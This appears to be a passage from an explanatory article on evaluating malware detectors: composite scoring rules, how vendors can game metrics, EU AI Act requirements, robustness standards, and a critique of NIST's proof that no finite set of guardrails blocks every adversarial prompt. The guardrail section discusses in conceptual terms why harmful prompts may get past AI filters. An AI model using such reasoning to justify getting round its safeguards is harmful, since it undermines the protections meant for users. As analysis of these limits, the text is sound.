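The average also penalizes ordinary mistakes twice, because accuracy under attack already counts them. And it mixes two kinds of score, since AUT here is based on F1 while the other two columns measure accuracy.

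### Taking the worst score or multiplying

Two other rules need no weights:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Worst of the three | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Product of the three | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

All three rules put B first, but they can rank other models differently. A model that scored 0.99 for accuracy, 0.55 under attack and 0.95 for AUT would narrowly beat B on the average (0.830 against 0.827), but would fall between B and C on the product (0.52) and below C on the worst score (0.55).

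Taking the worst score assumes that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. This suits a buyer whose opponent will find and use the weakest point. It also assumes that 0.70 is equally bad in every column, which is doubtful when one column is F1 and another is accuracy. Because only the lowest score counts, a detector that scored 0.70 on all three would tie with B, although B is better on two and equal on the third.

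Multiplying the scores treats equal percentage changes as equally valuable, so raising accuracy under attack from 0.40 to 0.44 counts as much as raising AUT from 0.80 to 0.88. A very low score therefore lowers the product sharply without cancelling the other scores entirely, and changing the units of one column does not affect the ranking. Accuracy under attack already includes ordinary accuracy, so the three scores are not independent and their product cannot be read as the probability of passing all three tests.

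### How vendors can game a score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Herzog and colleagues apply it to malware research, arguing that the pursuit of higher F1 scores has concealed unreliable model confidence.

A composite score lets vendors choose which component to improve, and the easiest one to improve may help customers the least. Suppose a buyer publishes the equal-weight formula and the attack it will use. A's vendor trains the detector against that one attack and raises its measured accuracy under attack from 0.40 to 0.85. A's composite rises to 0.85, above B's 0.83, but an attacker using a different method may still reduce A's accuracy to 0.40. A vendor that can choose the test year could also raise its score by picking a favorable one, since Drebin's AUT varied from 0.63 to 0.80 depending on the year.

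The choice of underlying metric can also make a model look more robust. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that testers often measure robustness as the difference between scores on ordinary and altered data, so the result can depend on which accuracy metric they use. The paper compares this with "fairness hacking", which means choosing whichever fairness metric makes a model look good.

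The detector from the first section catches 80 of 100 malicious files and flags 40 of 900 harmless ones. If an attack alters the malicious files so that the detector catches only 40 of them, accuracy falls only from 0.94 to 0.90, but F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.44. A vendor could report a loss of either 4 or 28 points from the same test.

### Reporting a profile

The alternative is to publish all the scores and discard only the dominated models. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A detector with scores of 0.92, 0.65 and 0.80 would be discarded because B is better on all three. Any weighted average with positive weights would rank it below B, so the buyer can drop it without first agreeing on weights.

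However, this rule doesn't eliminate A, B or C, so the buyer still has to choose among them, perhaps by setting a floor. If the buyer requires an accuracy under attack of at least 0.60, that rules out A, and the buyer can then choose B, which has the higher AUT of the remaining two. The floor is also a value judgement, but it is easier to discuss with a manager than a weight of 0.35.

Adding measures makes the rule weaker. If two models are equally good and each measure is an independent coin toss, the chance that a given model beats the other on every measure is 1 in 8 with three measures and about 1 in a billion with 30. Real measures are correlated, so the effect is less extreme, but each extra measure still gives a poor model another chance to avoid being ruled out. A lead of 0.001 on one measure is enough, even if it is due to luck.

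Herzog and colleagues ran into this problem in the January 2026 version of AURORA, their test of malware detectors' confidence, which they have since revised. They scored each detector on more than ten metrics in each of three collections of apps, which gave over 30 numbers per detector. Comparing detectors on all of these numbers would have ruled out almost none of them, because a detector could stay in contention by excelling on one metric in one collection.

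They therefore averaged four measures across the three collections: F1, its month-to-month volatility, the area under the risk-coverage curve, and the Mann-Kendall trend. The ten versions tested differed in the detector, its confidence score and the amount of initial training data. At each of four monthly label budgets, this comparison ruled out six to eight of them. DeepDrebin and one version of HCC, both initially trained on 4,800 apps instead of the full first year, were never ruled out, while every version of CADE was ruled out at every budget.

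Averaging over collections reintroduces weights. With 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin trained on the full first year did worse on all four averages than the version trained on 4,800 apps. Much of the difference came from the AndroZoo collection, where the full version had an F1 of 54% and the other version 71%. On Transcendent, the full version had the better F1 (83% against 81%) and the better risk-coverage area (1.4 against 1.9, where lower is better). A company whose apps resembled those in Transcendent might have preferred the full version despite its worse averages. Including the trend also favors detectors that start badly and improve.

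Four measures still seem a reasonable compromise. A buyer can do better by averaging only over data similar to its own and treating differences within the margin of error as ties.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act names no metric and sets no threshold, so it does not settle which measures count. It covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices, but probably not a malware detector for an ordinary company. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

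Nolte and colleagues find gaps in the Act, which leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider and doesn't define "consistent" performance. They suggest that low variance over time could count as consistency, but the acceptable amount depends on the context. A consistently bad detector would also pass a variance limit, so the limit needs to be paired with a minimum performance level.

The Act also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attempts by outsiders to manipulate them. Nolte and colleagues interpret this difference in wording as a slightly lower standard for attacks, which providers control less. In their reading, no complex model can resist every attack, so the Act requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable.

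These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The first of these dates was originally 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. One stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late.

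High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore keep using an old, unchanged model outside these rules even as its performance decays.

### What the standards require

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. Once the European Commission approves a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on subjects including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

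None of these is ready. The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, dates the draft to January 2027. DIN also lists a separate part on accuracy alone, which began only in August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, went out for comment in May 2026. The final versions could still set thresholds, but a provider preparing for 2027 has no thresholds to work towards.

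The international series ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, is further along. Its first part, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2021), describes a workflow in which a team states its goals, metrics and decision criteria, then plans the tests, runs them and interprets the results. If the system fails, the team returns to an earlier step, where it may add goals or modify the metrics. This is sensible engineering, but it lets a team keep changing metrics until the system passes, so readers need to know which metrics the team chose before it saw any results.

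The second part, by ISO/IEC (2023), explains how to select and apply formal methods, which prove robustness properties in the way that certificates do. The third, a December 2025 draft by ISO/IEC (2025), covers statistical tests and is the most demanding about process. An organization must:

- specify the disturbances the system should withstand, the metrics and the thresholds, and justify the thresholds in writing
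- test disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations
- collect representative data regularly once the system is in use, and test it against the same thresholds
- test a system that keeps learning on both the old and the new data

This is much closer to a usable rule than Article 15, and keeping the same thresholds makes it harder to hide a decline. But the organization still chooses the metrics and the thresholds, so two vendors could both follow the draft and publish results that aren't comparable.

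A good reason not to set a universal number is that the loss users can tolerate depends on the application. A regulator could still set how resilience is measured for each use, for example by specifying the attacks and the test period for a certain kind of medical device.

### NIST's proof and one-off certificates

If attackers keep finding new methods, a regulator also has to decide how long a pass should last. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof in support of monitoring and updating security continuously, rather than setting it up once. NIST concluded that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests, can withstand every adversarial prompt.

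Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, sets out the argument in full. Vassilev, a NIST scientist, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. A checker $C$ receives a statement $T$ and a possible proof $p$, and returns 1 only if $T$ is true and $p$ proves it. The theorem states that for any checker there is a true statement with

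$$C(T,p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The proof goes as follows:

1. Take the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, since anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Let $T$ be the statement "every program that outputs prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so $T$ is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
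3. Write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms $T$.
4. This program is short, because $n$ is the only part of it that grows, and writing $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits. If $n$ is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is about 10,020.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. The checker can therefore never confirm $T$ for any prompt, although $T$ is true for infinitely many.

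The theorem concerns the length of the shortest program that can produce a prompt. It doesn't address whether the prompt is harmful or gets past the guardrails, and every prompt in the proof comes from the set that the policy already blocks. The theorem would still hold for a guardrail that blocked every prompt, even though no attack could get past it. Vassilev and NIST conclude that some harmful prompt evades every guardrail, but the theorem alone can't show this.

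That conclusion needs a further premise, roughly that a useful system has to answer an open-ended range of requests and that no finite set of rules can separate out the harmful ones. Vassilev supports this premise with examples of ambiguous language, which are persuasive but not part of the proof. For instance, a historian, a student or a thief could ask to be shown how people break the encryption used by banks.

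The first theorem also assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. But with a finite number of possible prompts, a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, and a filter using it would catch them all. Nobody could compile the list, since there are more than $10^{300}$ possible prompts of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. The obstacle for real systems is therefore the number of prompts, which Vassilev also stresses, rather than incompleteness. The second proof has a further problem in one of its two cases, where the statement $T$ is false and the checker is right not to confirm it.

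Updating would not avoid this kind of limit anyway. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) bases its argument on several theorems, including Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial kind of behaviour. The paper argues that the same obstacle applies to deciding whether a self-modifying system's changes preserve safety. Such results rule out a method that works for every system, but not proofs about a particular model under a stated threat model, such as Calzavara and colleagues' analysis of decision trees.

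NIST's advice is still sound, and it rests on firmer evidence than the theorem. In its announcement, NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, using updates to block them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack cost more than attackers can spend. The dollar estimates for jailbreaks are attempts to measure roughly this cost.

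A certificate issued once covers one version of a system against the attacks and data considered at the time. It should name the version, attacks and data, and lapse when any of them changes materially. Updates can weaken a model's defences, as they did for the hardened Android detectors, so a vendor that updates every month but tests under attack once a year can't vouch for the version in use.

### A minimum report

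Whichever scores a vendor publishes, a buyer needs five further pieces of information to interpret them:

- Threat model: what the attacker knows, may change and may spend, which attacks the tester tried, and what any success rate is counted over. B's 0.70 applies to one attack strength only.
- Time span: the dates of the training and test data, the length of each period, and whether anyone updated the model in between. B's AUT of 0.85 covers four periods without retraining, and a fifth could be much worse.
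- Baseline: the same model's scores when new and without an attack, and those of an ordinary alternative on the same data. Without these, a buyer can't tell a decline from a model that was always poor.
- Uncertainty: the number of cases and the margin of error, with results from several test periods where possible. With 1,000 test files, B's 0.70 has a 95% margin of about 0.03 from sampling alone. It is also only an upper bound.
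- Who can retrain: whether the vendor, the customer or nobody can update the model, where the new labels come from, and how long an update takes from the first alarm to installation. A customer who has to wait a year for each update should look at how the detector performs after a year without one.
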